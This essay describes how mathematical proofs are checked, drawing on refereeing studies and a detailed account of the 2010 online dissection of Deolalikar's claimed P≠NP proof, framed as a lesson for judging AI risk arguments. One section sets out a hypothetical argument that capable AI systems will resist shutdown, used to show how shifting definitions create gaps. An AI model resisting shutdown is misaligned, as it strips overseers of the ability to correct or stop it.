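# Blog scrutiny and journal acceptance: the Deolalikar and Mochizuki proofs, and what they show about checking AI risk arguments

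## How a mathematical proof comes to be accepted

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows, step by step, from axioms and established results. Once mathematicians accept a proof, the statement counts as a theorem and others may build on it. Until then it remains a conjecture, however strong the evidence for it. Acceptance usually starts at a journal, whose editors ask an expert to assess the manuscript before publishing it.

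Two well-known cases do not fit that pattern. In August 2010, mathematicians writing on blogs and a wiki found serious flaws in Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP, a central open problem in computer science. This took about a week and involved no journal. In 2021, a journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, although leading experts said that one step did not follow, and the dispute remains unresolved. Both cases matter outside mathematics because many arguments about danger from artificial intelligence (AI) circulate online without review by an editor or referee, and non-specialist readers have to decide how much weight to give them.

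Published proofs contain fewer steps than the definition suggests. Authors skip what they consider routine because a proof with every step would be too long for anyone to take in. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) describes the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between steps that the author checked and then left out for brevity and steps that the author never checked directly. A reader usually cannot tell which kind is missing. In disputes over proofs, a gap is a step that does not follow from what the author has established, whether or not anyone can later repair it.

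### What a referee checks

In refereeing, experts chosen by a journal's editors confidentially assess a manuscript before publication. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people about refereeing, 87 of them editors of mathematics journals, and collected 100 technical reports, 120 shorter opinions and 50 emails. The editors spoke mostly about higher-ranking journals, so his findings probably describe better-than-average refereeing.

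Editors at leading journals first ask senior mathematicians for "quick opinions" on whether a result is important. Greiffenhagen examines this practice separately in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*. If the opinions are favourable, the editors then look for someone to check whether the proof is right, often a younger mathematician. Most papers get only one technical referee, because editors regard a second full reading as a waste of scarce labour. Interviewees said this refereeing normally takes eight to ten hours, though one recalled spending about six weeks doing nothing but refereeing one paper.

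Few referees read a proof line by line. They look for the outline of the argument, then for the steps they would not know how to carry out themselves. Experts who have worked on the same problem often know where the difficulty lies; one described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, where the decisive step had to come. Plausible passages get less attention. Another referee admitted to reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and simply believing the second. Referees read more closely when a result looks too strong for its methods or when the level of detail suddenly drops. Reading selectively saves time, but an error can survive in a passage that author and referee both find obvious.

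Referees usually know who wrote the paper, and many check less when the author has a good record in the area. Editors defend this by saying that the author is responsible for the result. One editor told Greiffenhagen that correctness was 100% the author's responsibility and also 85% the referee's.

Editors disagree about how much checking to expect from referees. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals and received 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered the question about checking proofs, six wanted the referee to check all of them in detail and five wanted only some checked, though one of the six was also happy with a referee who checked only some. On average, the editors judged that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, with averages of 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of mid-level ones. With so few replies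 these figures are rough, but the difference matches what several of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said about lower-level journals. Some thought that refereeing hardly happens there, although one pointed out that referees there may have more time.

Referees more often get stuck on a step they cannot follow than find a plain error, and they do not know whether the fault lies in the proof or in their own understanding. The author usually resolves such queries with a clearer explanation. Nick Katz, a referee of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, emailed Wiles frequent questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the flaw when he attended Wiles's lectures on the proof. Wiles later repaired it. Occasionally the author remains sure of a proof while the referee remains unconvinced but cannot point to a definite mistake. One editor could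 not get anyone to comment on a paper and learned why only at a party, where a specialist said that people in the field doubted the result but had not yet found the error.

Mathematicians do not always agree on whether an argument is a proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. They found a strong consensus on those that used standard methods, but disagreement over one visual and one computer-assisted argument. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found less agreement when they showed 109 research mathematicians a single argument from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians were substantially divided over whether it was valid, and those who had accepted it usually still did after seeing a reason other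 mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

Referees' recommendations still agree more in mathematics than elsewhere. Geist and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.78 at one mathematical conference and ranged from 0.20 to 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science. It averaged 0.13 across four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science. However, referees consider importance as well as correctness when they recommend accepting or rejecting a paper, so these figures don't measure agreement about proofs alone.

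### Journal acceptance, informal scrutiny and expert acceptance

People often say that a proof "has been accepted" without saying by whom. The phrase can mean at least three things, and a reader who cannot follow the proof learns something different from each.

Journal acceptance is an editorial decision to publish, and the reasons for it usually aren't made public. Readers learn only that at least one competent person has probably read the important parts and found nothing fatal. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty", and almost all of them trusted a published paper more than a preprint, a paper its author makes public before or without refereeing. Some journals refuse any manuscript that relies on a result no journal has yet accepted.

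A journal's readers cannot see how carefully a referee checked a proof. Geist and colleagues retell an extreme case from the 1950s, the Arrow–Debreu theorem in mathematical economics. The journal picked the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the argument thoroughly, and he objected strongly to publication. The editors published it anyway, relying on another referee's report of a few lines and a comment from an associate editor who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. Economists soon accepted the theorem, and they could not have learned from the journal how lightly it had been checked.

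The pressure on referees has not eased. Moreno (2026), editor-in-chief of a journal on complex networks, writes in *Peer Review at Capacity* that editors may settle for available referees instead of ideal ones, and that peer review never guaranteed correctness. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports that, in its author's experience, few referees in economic theory read the proofs.

Informal scrutiny is public criticism of a claim by anyone who chooses to read it, on blogs, wikis or forums, with no editor deciding the outcome. Its great advantage for outsiders is that they can see the reasons. Someone who cannot judge the mathematics can still see whether a critic has named a particular step, whether the author has replied, and whether other specialists found the reply adequate. Silence is much harder to interpret, because it may mean that many experts looked and found nothing wrong,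 or that nobody looked. According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, some mathematicians think this hardly matters, because people will find the errors in an important preprint when they try to use it, and errors in an unimportant one do no harm. Most interviewees were still unwilling to give up refereeing, partly because it ensures that somebody reads each paper.

A result has expert acceptance when most specialists with no stake in it use it and can explain why it holds. This acceptance grows mainly through use. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments and found that they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them. Mistakes come to light when somebody tries to apply a theorem or prove it another way, and the person who made the mistake is often the one who finds it.

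The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether P equals NP, and its rules reflect this order of events. Before it awards the prize, a solution must appear in a refereed journal, two years must then pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept the solution.

Expert acceptance also depends on how the author writes the proof. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (2023) calls a proof transferable when a typical expert can become convinced of the theorem from the text and what they already know. An argument that convinces only its author and a few close associates gives other specialists nothing they can use or explain, so it cannot gain expert acceptance even if it is correct.

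Expert acceptance is the best evidence of the three for a reader who cannot follow the proof, though it comes slowly and rests partly on experts trusting one another. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014), in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident of a result on another person's authority, and sometimes remain less than fully convinced by a proof they have read. Dreher and Heinze (2018) describe a survey in which mathematicians said they frequently accept a theorem because its proof appeared long ago and nobody has contradicted it. Full professors relied on the community and its journals less often than doctoral students and postdocs did.

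Mathematicians sometimes have little choice but to trust a proof they have not checked. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem in geometry ran to 1,728 pages in preprint, and Thomas Hales, a mathematician who wanted to cite it, thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year. Such trust can be misplaced. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses flawed proofs whose plan was sound enough for mathematicians to repair them, and also accepted "proofs" that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. Outsiders must also identify the disinterested specialists, and philosophers have proposed tests for doing so.

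### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, which has an exact grammar and a fixed list of permitted steps. Rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language is called formalization. The user enters the definitions, the statement and then the proof. Where the original author wrote "it is easy to see", somebody has to supply the missing steps or get the program to find them.

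The idea behind computer verification is older than the software. In *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, Hamami (2019) describes a near-orthodox view among mathematicians that doubting an ordinary proof ultimately means doubting whether someone could translate it into a formal language. With a proof assistant, mathematicians can carry out the translation and test the result. People must still confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because a program can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Computer verification was still not a normal part of publishing a proof when Greiffenhagen's study appeared in 2023.

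### Conceptual arguments about AI risk

A conceptual AI risk argument is an argument that AI is or is not dangerous, based mainly on definitions, premises and inference rather than on an experiment. Here is a short version of a familiar one.

1. A system that someone has switched off can no longer reach its goal, so staying switched on helps with almost any goal.
2. Developers will build systems that are good at finding and taking whatever steps help with their goals.
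3. Developers have no reliable way to give such systems goals that lead them to accept shutdown.

Conclusion: some of these systems will probably resist shutdown.

Experiments can provide evidence about the second and third premises, but whether the conclusion follows depends heavily on what "goal" means. The first premise concerns a goal that a system can advance only while it keeps running. A developer might say that a system pursues goals simply because it completes the tasks users set, many of which do not require it to keep running afterwards. If the meaning shifts between premises, the argument has a gap, much as a proof can. Closing the gap would not show that the premises are true, and no proof assistant can settle that.

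An outsider who meets an argument like this in a forum post or a preprint may well take the lack of refereeing as a warning sign. A referee is a reader the author did not choose, and without one the outsider cannot tell whether any independent expert has read the argument closely. An author who expects a hostile report also has a motive to publish where no editor will ask for one. The people who do read the post may share the author's assumptions. A little evidence from mathematics suggests that readers are less critical when the author is familiar. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante gave nine mathematicians arguments to assess. Most accepted an argument when they believed a colleague had written it, but were more critical of the same argument when they believed an undergraduate had.

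The warning has less force if the available refereeing is hurried. At machine-learning conferences, a main outlet for technical work on AI, referees are either unpaid volunteers or authors who must review in return for having their own papers considered. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges these conferences to open a track for refutations, notes that even the most careful referees have only several weeks. An author may also skip refereeing for innocent reasons, such as speed or the lack of a suitable journal. So a lack of refereeing justifies some caution but doesn't show that an argument is wrong, and much depends on whether others have checked it as a referee would. Can informal scrutiny check conceptual AI risk arguments as well as mathematicians expect referees to check proofs?

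## August 2010: Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP

Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, tried to prove that P ≠ NP by combining logic with statistical physics. The specialists who examined his paper online found serious flaws in both parts of the argument.

### P, NP and satisfiability

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For example, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* contrasts multiplication with the problem of a travelling salesman who has to visit n cities within a fixed mileage. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the miles, but the fastest known methods for finding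 one take more than 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 cities. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

Deolalikar worked with a problem called satisfiability, or SAT. It concerns formulas such as this one:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)

Each variable is either true or false, and each bracket is a clause. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. If all three variables are false, the first clause is false. Five of the eight possible choices make all three clauses true, including the one where x is true and the other two variables are false. A person can try all eight choices for three variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰.

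In k-SAT every clause has k parts, so the example is a 3-SAT formula. Computers can solve 2-SAT in polynomial time. For k ≥ 3 the problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. To prove P ≠ NP, it is therefore enough to show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves k-SAT for one value of k ≥ 3. This is hard because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

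### The strategy of the paper

The paper was about 100 pages long. Davis (2010), in *purported proof that P != NP*, reproduced its abstract, which sets out an argument by contradiction. Deolalikar assumed that P = NP, which would give a polynomial-time algorithm for k-SAT, and tried to show that the solutions of random k-SAT formulas would then have a simpler structure than they actually have.

Deolalikar began by describing P in terms of logic rather than machines. In the 1980s Moshe Vardi and Neil Immerman had proved that polynomial-time computations on ordered structures correspond exactly to formulas in a certain logic. A structure is a collection of elements with relations between them, and a k-SAT formula can be encoded as one. The logic consists of first-order formulas, which describe elements and relations using "for all" and "there is", plus an operation called a least fixed point.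 One computes a least fixed point by applying the same formula repeatedly, adding whatever it picks out, until nothing new appears. For example, one can find every railway station reachable from Paris by starting with Paris, adding each station one stop away from a station already on the list, and repeating until the list stops growing.

Each stage of that computation checks only one stop ahead. More generally, a first-order formula can express only properties that depend on a limited number of small neighbourhoods in the structure. Deolalikar argued that this limit applies to the whole computation, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can therefore create only weak dependencies between distant variables.

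He measured this by counting parameters, the numbers needed to specify a probability distribution. If an algorithm completes many partly filled-in assignments, its answers form a distribution over solutions. A distribution over n true-or-false variables can require as many as 2ⁿ − 1 parameters, one for the probability of each combination except the last. If the variables are independent, n parameters are enough. Distributions in which each variable depends directly on only a few others fall in between. Deolalikar claimed that polynomial-time algorithms produce only distributions with relatively few parameters, at most about 2 raised to a fixed power of log n, which is far less than 2ⁿ for large n.

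The last part of the argument came from statistical physics. As the number of clauses per variable in a random k-SAT formula rises, solutions become rarer and eventually disappear. Before they disappear, for large enough k, they split into exponentially many clusters. Solutions in different clusters differ in a number of variables proportional to n, and within a cluster many variables are frozen, meaning they have the same value in every solution. Deolalikar claimed that for k of 9 or more, such a set of solutions needs more parameters than any polynomial-time algorithm can supply. If both claims held, assuming P = NP would lead to a contradiction.

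### From a private email to a public examination

Deolalikar first announced the proof privately, in an email to 22 researchers at 21:28 UTC on Friday 6 August. *Origin of the Buzz* (Friedman, 2010) reprints the email. The recipients included Stephen Cook, who formulated the P versus NP problem, and Immerman. Deolalikar invited comments and did not ask the recipients to keep the paper private. He also told them he had kept technical details to a minimum, which later made the paper hard to check.

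The paper was public by the next day. Kreinovich's *P=/=NP?* (2010) cites a blog post by Greg Baker of Simon Fraser University, with the date 7 August in its URL. On the technology site Slashdot, morsch's *Claimed Proof That P != NP* credited Baker with breaking the story and publishing the email. Cook forwarded the announcement to colleagues in Toronto, writing, "This appears to be a relatively serious claim to have solved P vs NP." Some of the caution in his endorsement was lost as it spread. A week later, in Communications of the ACM, Richard Lipton, a complexity theorist at Georgia Tech, remembered Cook as having called the paper "a serious effort".

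Much of the discussion took place on Lipton's blog about P versus NP. He published his first post on the proof, *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?* (2010), on Sunday 8 August, after only glancing at the paper. The first commenter expected Deolalikar's method to rule out only a certain class of polynomial-time algorithms. Shortly after midnight, Cris Moore of the University of New Mexico pointed out that an easy problem, XORSAT, has the same kind of clustered solutions as k-SAT. Both comments anticipated objections that specialists worked out in detail over the following days.

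By Monday afternoon Lipton had enough comments that he and Ken Regan of the University at Buffalo grouped them into four main objections. In *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (2010), they traced three of these to the use of logic and one to the use of random k-SAT. Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, had bet $200,000 that the proof would fail, without having read it in detail.

On Tuesday the discussion became better organised. In *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP* (2010), Lipton named a group trying to understand the paper: Regan, Gil Kalai, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao. Participants were already collecting objections on a wiki that Venkatasubramanian says he helped set up (*P vs NP*, 2010). Lipton also suggested that Deolalikar first try his method on something easier, such as a known theorem that a much weaker kind of computation cannot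 solve SAT. If the method could not prove that, it was unlikely to prove P ≠ NP.

By Wednesday 11 August Deolalikar had revised the paper several times and added a chapter on parameters, and he let Lipton publish a reply to one of the main objections. A reader who compared the new draft with the wiki found most of the listed typos uncorrected and took this as a sign that he had not yet dealt with the larger issues listed there either. On Thursday Immerman wrote to Deolalikar about the logic and suggested that Lipton publish the letter. On Saturday Tao posted what he thought was the fundamental problem on the other side of the argument.

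On Sunday 15 August, Lipton and Regan (2010) summed up the week in *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old*. By then Deolalikar had posted a three-page synopsis and promised to answer the objections in a new version, which he would submit to a journal. Readers had left more than a thousand comments on Lipton's blog that week, according to Science News.

Lipton told readers of Communications of the ACM that he did not yet know whether the proof was correct, but Aaronson wrote in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* that there was a clear consensus that it was fatally flawed as it stood. The detailed objections support Aaronson's view.

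### The flaw in the logic

Vardi and Immerman's theorem requires an ordered structure, one in which a relation puts all the elements in a line. An order is awkward for an argument about small neighbourhoods, because it relates every element to every other, making them all neighbours. Deolalikar therefore used only a successor relation, which links each element to the next. This was legitimate in itself, because fixed-point logic with a successor relation still describes all of P.

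Immerman's letter, which Lipton published in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar’s Proof?* (2010), concerned two further assumptions. Deolalikar had assumed that no stage of the computation depends on the order, because the final answer, whether the formula is satisfiable, does not. Immerman replied that the stages can depend on the order even when the answer doesn't, because a computation can rebuild the whole order from the successor relation. With eight elements in a row, for example, the computation starts with only the pairs of adjacent elements. By joining pairs end to end, it obtains all pairs up to two places apart, then four, then eight. After three rounds it has the complete order, and every element is a neighbour of every other.

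The other assumption was that every fixed point can be monadic, meaning that the computation builds up a set of single elements instead of a relation between two or more. The rebuilt order relates pairs of elements, so it is not monadic. Deolalikar proposed to avoid this problem by treating each pair, or longer tuple, as a single element of a larger structure. But a computation on pairs needs links between each pair and its members, and these links put any two pairs only a few steps apart, however large the structure is. For example, (1, 2) is connected to (7, 8) through (1, 8), which shares 1 with the first pair and 8 with the second.

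Deolalikar had left those links out. Immerman concluded that the logic no longer describes all of P when it has only a successor relation and monadic fixed points. Anuj Dawar, who had raised the point about order on Lipton's blog the day before, added that the class becomes even smaller if every stage must also be independent of the order. It then cannot even express whether a number of items is odd or even (parity). Any ordinary computer can determine this by counting. Proving that SAT lies outside such a weak class would therefore not show that SAT lies outside P.

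Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, noted that three other specialists, Albert Atserias, Dawar and Steven Lindell, had made very similar objections before Immerman's letter appeared. The list that Lipton and Regan drew up on Monday already included a doubt about tuples that Paul Christiano and David Barrington had raised. Since so many readers questioned the same step, it is unlikely that Immerman had simply misread the paper.

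In his synopsis, Deolalikar said he no longer needed small neighbourhoods. He would rely instead on another property of first-order formulas, which he said held whether or not the fixed points were monadic. Lipton and Regan were not satisfied, because he had still not shown that the class he was describing was P. They called the problem potentially fatal and noted that nobody had disputed Immerman's claim. Some participants thought Deolalikar could repair the logic but expected the proof to fail elsewhere.

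### Easy problems with the same structure

Readers can sometimes tell that a proof is wrong before they find the faulty step. In *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (2010), Lipton described a test he uses on his own work. If the same argument, slightly changed, would also prove something known to be false, the argument must contain a mistake. For P ≠ NP, the natural test cases are 2-SAT and XORSAT, which resemble k-SAT but are in P. A valid argument that k-SAT is hard must fail when applied to them. Lipton credited Avi Wigderson and Ryan Williams, among others, with pressing this kind of objection.

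In XORSAT a clause is true when an odd number of its parts are true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false turns a set of clauses into simple equations about odd and even sums:

1. w + x + y is odd.
2. x + y + z is even.
3. w + x + z is odd.

Adding the first and third equations cancels w and x, which each appear twice, and leaves y + z even, so y and z are equal. The second equation then forces x to be 0. Since x is 0, the first equation makes w and y different. Either w is 1 and the rest are 0, or y and z are 1 and the rest are 0.

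This method, Gaussian elimination, takes about n³ steps for n equations in n variables, so XORSAT is in P. But this small system has some of the features that Deolalikar connected with hardness. The variable x is frozen at 0. The two solutions differ in three of the four variables, and changing any single variable in either solution breaks at least one equation.

Moore explained in a comment to Lipton and Regan that once a random XORSAT system has enough equations, its solutions split into exponentially many clusters, with distances between them proportional to n. Mathematicians had proved this and knew the exact density at which it happens, whereas for k-SAT they had only bounds. Yet Gaussian elimination solves XORSAT efficiently, so clustering alone isn't enough to make a problem hard.

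Moore also doubted that hardness begins where clustering does. In a comment on Lipton's first post, he gave the example of colouring random networks with three colours. The physicist Lenka Zdeborová had calculated that clustering starts at an average of 4 links per node, but Moore and Dimitris Achlioptas had proved that a simple algorithm still works up to 4.03.

Deolalikar had foreseen the XORSAT objection and answered it in the paper. In the reply that Lipton published, he said that XORSAT is not a counterexample because its equations are linear and so give a short description of the solutions, and that 2-SAT never enters the clustered phase. Achlioptas saw some merit in the point about linearity. He commented on Lipton's Tuesday post that the centres of the clusters in XORSAT follow a linear pattern and that there is no reason to expect this in k-SAT. But he also said that, as far as he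 knew, nobody had proved anything about where the k-SAT clusters lie.

So Deolalikar still had to prove that the solutions of k-SAT have no short description. One commenter on his reply called the argument circular. We know that the solutions of XORSAT have a short description because we know an efficient way to solve it. If k-SAT had an undiscovered efficient algorithm, its solutions might have an equally short description that nobody had noticed. Assuming that they have none comes close to assuming that k-SAT is hard, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

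Williams made a similar point using k-SAT alone, and the formula at the start of this section shows how it works. One of its solutions makes x true and the other variables false. Exchange "x" and "not x" everywhere:

(not x or y or z) and (x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z)

Making every variable false now satisfies the formula. Each solution of the old formula corresponds to a solution of the new one with the value of x reversed, so the distances between solutions are unchanged. Williams could do the same to any satisfiable formula, however hard, and get one whose solutions have the same shape but which an algorithm can satisfy by trying "all false". So the shape of a formula's set of solutions is not enough to determine whether the formula is hard or trivial for an algorithm. This is not a method for solving SAT, because the exchange requires already knowing a solution.

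In the discussion of Lipton and Regan's list, Williams called his objections "not rigorous" because he was not identifying where the proof broke. Another participant, harrison, replied that a proof of P ≠ NP needs only a property that guarantees hardness and that k-SAT has, not one that every hard problem has. That is correct, but XORSAT shows that clustering does not guarantee hardness. Something else had to separate k-SAT from XORSAT, and the only candidate Deolalikar offered was the number of parameters.

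### The missing definition of a parameter

Nobody could find a definition of this number in the paper. A commenter using the name vloodin pointed out that a k-SAT formula is itself a short description of its solutions. By that count, even the hardest formula has few parameters, so Deolalikar must have meant something else. In the comments on Immerman's letter, vloodin asked a participant with a background in statistical physics, who replied that physicists never speak of such a number and admitted to having no idea what Deolalikar meant by it.

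Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist, had complained about the same vagueness on Lipton's blog two days earlier. He wanted a list of lemmas that together implied the theorem, so that readers could try to verify or refute each one. Without such a list, readers had to guess what a passage might mean and could reject it only if no possible reading worked.

Tao started a wiki page to define the idea precisely, and this exposed the problem. There are two reasonable ways to count parameters. The stricter one considers only the variables in the original formula. The looser one also allows auxiliary variables, such as the intermediate results of a computation, and drops them at the end, a step called projection. A distribution that is simple before projection can be complicated afterwards.

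The difference can be seen in a random string of 20 digits, each 0 or 1, with an even number of 1s. Any 19 of the digits can take any values, but together they determine the remaining one. A table showing how the last digit depends on the others has 2¹⁹ (524,288) rows. Now suppose a computer records after each digit whether the total so far is odd or even. Each record depends only on the previous record and the new digit, so its table has four rows, and the last digit depends only on the record just before it. The description is short if it includes these records, but without them the last digit again depends directly on all 19 others.

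A polynomial-time algorithm can use auxiliary variables of this kind, so its output is simple only under the looser count. Deolalikar's argument about random k-SAT could at best show that the solutions are complicated under the stricter count. Both can be true, so he did not have the contradiction he needed. Science News compared his mistake to assuming that a shadow must be smaller and simpler than the object that casts it.

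Neither count makes the argument work. The string of 20 digits is an XORSAT problem with a single equation, so by the stricter count some very easy problems are complicated too. By the looser count XORSAT is simple, as it should be, but then Deolalikar would have to prove that k-SAT is complicated even with auxiliary variables. In the comments on Lipton and Regan's summary, vloodin argued that this would require showing that no small circuit can generate k-SAT solutions at random. Such a proof, vloodin thought, would probably run into known obstacles in complexity theory, and would bring nobody closer to proving P ≠ NP.

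Participants in the same discussion disagreed about which flaw mattered most. vloodin thought the confusion over projection was the only flaw Deolalikar could not fix. Another participant called the trouble with the logic "something of a sideshow" by comparison, but added that this was clear only in hindsight. They thought a precise definition would have revealed the difficulties much sooner, probably to Deolalikar himself before he sent the paper to anyone. Regan thought the two flaws were connected. If the logic describes too small a class, the proof is not about P, and if someone corrects the logic to cover all of P, the gap over projection appears.

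### Tao's three questions about correctness

In a comment that Lipton quoted on 11 August, Tao distinguished three things that people could mean by asking whether the proof was correct. The first was whether the paper could prove P ≠ NP after minor changes, and the second was whether it could do so after major changes. The third was whether its general strategy, which uses independence properties of random k-SAT and similar structures, could establish any worthwhile result that separates one complexity class from another.

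A referee's recommendation to reject would probably have covered only the first two questions. That day, Tao answered "No" to the first and "Probably not, unless substantial new ideas are added" to the second. He considered the third still open and worth pursuing, though at a slower pace. Immerman's letter and the discovery of the problem with projection came later. By 15 August, Lipton and Regan reported that the community had settled on "No" for the first two questions and most probably "No" for the third.

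The third question kept some participants interested after the proof had failed. One suggested in a comment below Immerman's letter that the method might still show that some restricted type of algorithm cannot solve random k-SAT. Jan Krajíček pointed out that researchers in proof complexity, which studies how long proofs must be, already had results of that form for several types of algorithm. Another commenter answered that, as far as he knew, only a few of those results covered random formulas, so a new method might still be useful there.

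Tao drew a more general lesson, which Venkatasubramanian quoted. Problems such as k-SAT and XORSAT seem to behave alike on average but differ completely in their hardest cases, so it is difficult to use average behaviour, such as the clustering of solutions to random formulas, to prove that a problem is hard in the worst case. Tao supposed that experts already knew this but thought it worth stating openly. Anyone who tries a similar proof can now start by checking whether it would also imply that XORSAT is hard.

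Deolalikar did not withdraw the paper. Science News reported that he claimed to have fixed the errors and would submit a revised version to a journal. But a year later, a reader of Lipton's *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later* (2011) was still asking whether any journal had it.

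## Why the 2010 scrutiny worked, and how far it generalises

Deolalikar's critics had advantages that most reviewers lack. The problem was famous, and many people wanted to know the answer. "P ≠ NP" means the same thing to every complexity theorist, so Deolalikar could not defend his paper by reinterpreting its conclusion. Earlier work had also produced several tests that any correct proof must pass.

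Aaronson put some of these tests into a list of eight warning signs. The most important sign is that the author cannot immediately explain why the proof fails for easy problems such as XORSAT. Aaronson was fairly sure that every attempt he had seen failed this test. A real proof should also settle some easier open questions and yield known results about restricted kinds of circuit as special cases.

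Other signs on the list are only clues, since a correct proof could be badly organised or come from a boastful author. Specialists also disagreed on how to read them. Aaronson distrusted proofs that rely on descriptive complexity, the branch of logic Deolalikar used, because small differences in how one encodes a problem can change its difficulty enormously. William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *My last post on the alleged P NE NP paper* (2010), took the use of descriptive complexity as a good sign, because it was one of the few techniques nobody had shown to be hopeless. Atserias, one of the specialists who found the flaw in the logic, told Aaronson he was being unfair to the field and that experts find these subtleties trivial.

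The tests would have achieved little without qualified people to apply them. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, Aaronson named seven leading researchers who were working on the paper, including Tao, Gowers, Impagliazzo and Wigderson. Immerman, Regan and the other specialists who wrote detailed objections bring the total to about a dozen. Many of them met on Lipton's blog. Experts often avoid online discussions because they expect to be drowned out or denied credit, and one reader's hunch was that they came to the blog because they trusted Lipton to prevent both.

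### The cost in experts' time

Lipton wrote in Communications of the ACM that the paper had taken up his Sunday and then the rest of the week. Nobody seems to have counted the total hours. If a dozen specialists spent 20 hours each, the total was 240 hours, about 25 times what a referee normally spends. That is six full working weeks, about as long as one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent on a single paper. On this guess, the specialists did about as much work as one exceptionally thorough referee, but they did it much faster, and together they knew both the logic and the statistical physics, which few referees would.

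Some observers saw the start of a new kind of peer review. Cameron Neylon, a scientist and journal editor, wrote during the week that online reviewers were testing the proof far more efficiently than traditional refereeing could. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who advocates open science, had told him that an organised collaboration was forming. Neylon expected only prominent work to attract this much attention and approved, because he thought most papers are never cited and do not justify a reviewer's time. Lipton was more cautious, writing that the Internet could cut months of checking to days "if the occasion warrants" but "may not replace referees yet".

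Lance Fortnow, Gasarch's co-author on the Computational Complexity blog, had received Deolalikar's original email and thought the paper had not deserved the attention. In the blog's *But This One Is Different* (2010), he recalled looking at the paper briefly and stopping at a sentence about what the output of a polynomial-time algorithm "must" satisfy. Many failed proofs assume that an algorithm has to work with the meaning of a problem, when it can ignore that meaning. Fortnow filed the paper with many others in a folder called "Why Me?", and later wished he had been more negative in public. Gasarch had also been sceptical from the start, because there had been no earlier progress to build on. He was glad that people had learned some complexity theory from the episode, but warned that spending too much time on such papers would be bad for the field.

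Fortnow's readers argued about this in the comments. Some admired Tao and Gowers for working through a badly written paper, and complained that the sceptics had dismissed it without giving reasons. Others replied that everyone has to filter what they read, and that the sceptics had filtered correctly. The sceptics did predict the outcome, but anyone who rejects every claimed proof of P ≠ NP will nearly always be right, and will also reject the correct proof if one ever appears. Fortnow's suspicion about the word "must" was better than a blanket rule because it concerned a particular step, but an outsider could not have learned from it whether Deolalikar had an answer. To find that out, people had to read the paper and press him.

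Aaronson was grateful to them, but he wrote that such a heroic effort would not scale if claims of this quality began to arrive several times a year.

### Aaronson's $200,000 offer

Aaronson wanted to tell people how confident he was without first studying 103 pages on his holiday. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn't*, he promised to add $200,000 to the million-dollar Clay prize if Deolalikar won it for this proof. Deolalikar would pay nothing if the proof failed. Aaronson later said he had spent a sleepless night with the manuscript before making the offer.

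Aaronson's $200,000 offer conveyed confidence because it would have been expensive for someone who was unsure. Its expected cost was $200,000 multiplied by the probability of having to pay, or $20,000 at the 10% one commenter gave. Another commenter guessed that Aaronson valued getting his message across at about $100 and inferred a probability of 0.05%, though that figure is very rough. Aaronson said that a proof of P ≠ NP would change his life so much that losing the money would be the least of it, so he may have minded the risk less than the calculation assumes.

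Several complexity theorists thanked Aaronson, because they could now answer emails about the proof with a link to his post. But some journalists did not realise that he was expressing doubt, and a colleague warned that the offer drew attention to snap judgments instead of technical evaluation. Others called it nasty, as if he were betting against Deolalikar himself. Aaronson then set an expiry date of 1 January 2019 to make clear that the bet concerned one claim. By 12 August he had decided the offer was counterproductive, because people's reactions depended on what they thought of his motives. He later admitted that he should probably have stated his reasons instead.

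Readers who knew Aaronson's record could take his offer as some evidence that the proof was wrong, but it didn't help anyone find the error.

### What became of Deolalikar's paper

Gasarch gave Deolalikar until 26 August to repair every flaw or retract the claim, and wrote that Deolalikar would otherwise cease to be a serious researcher. One commenter replied that Deolalikar had no obligation to meet an arbitrary deadline.

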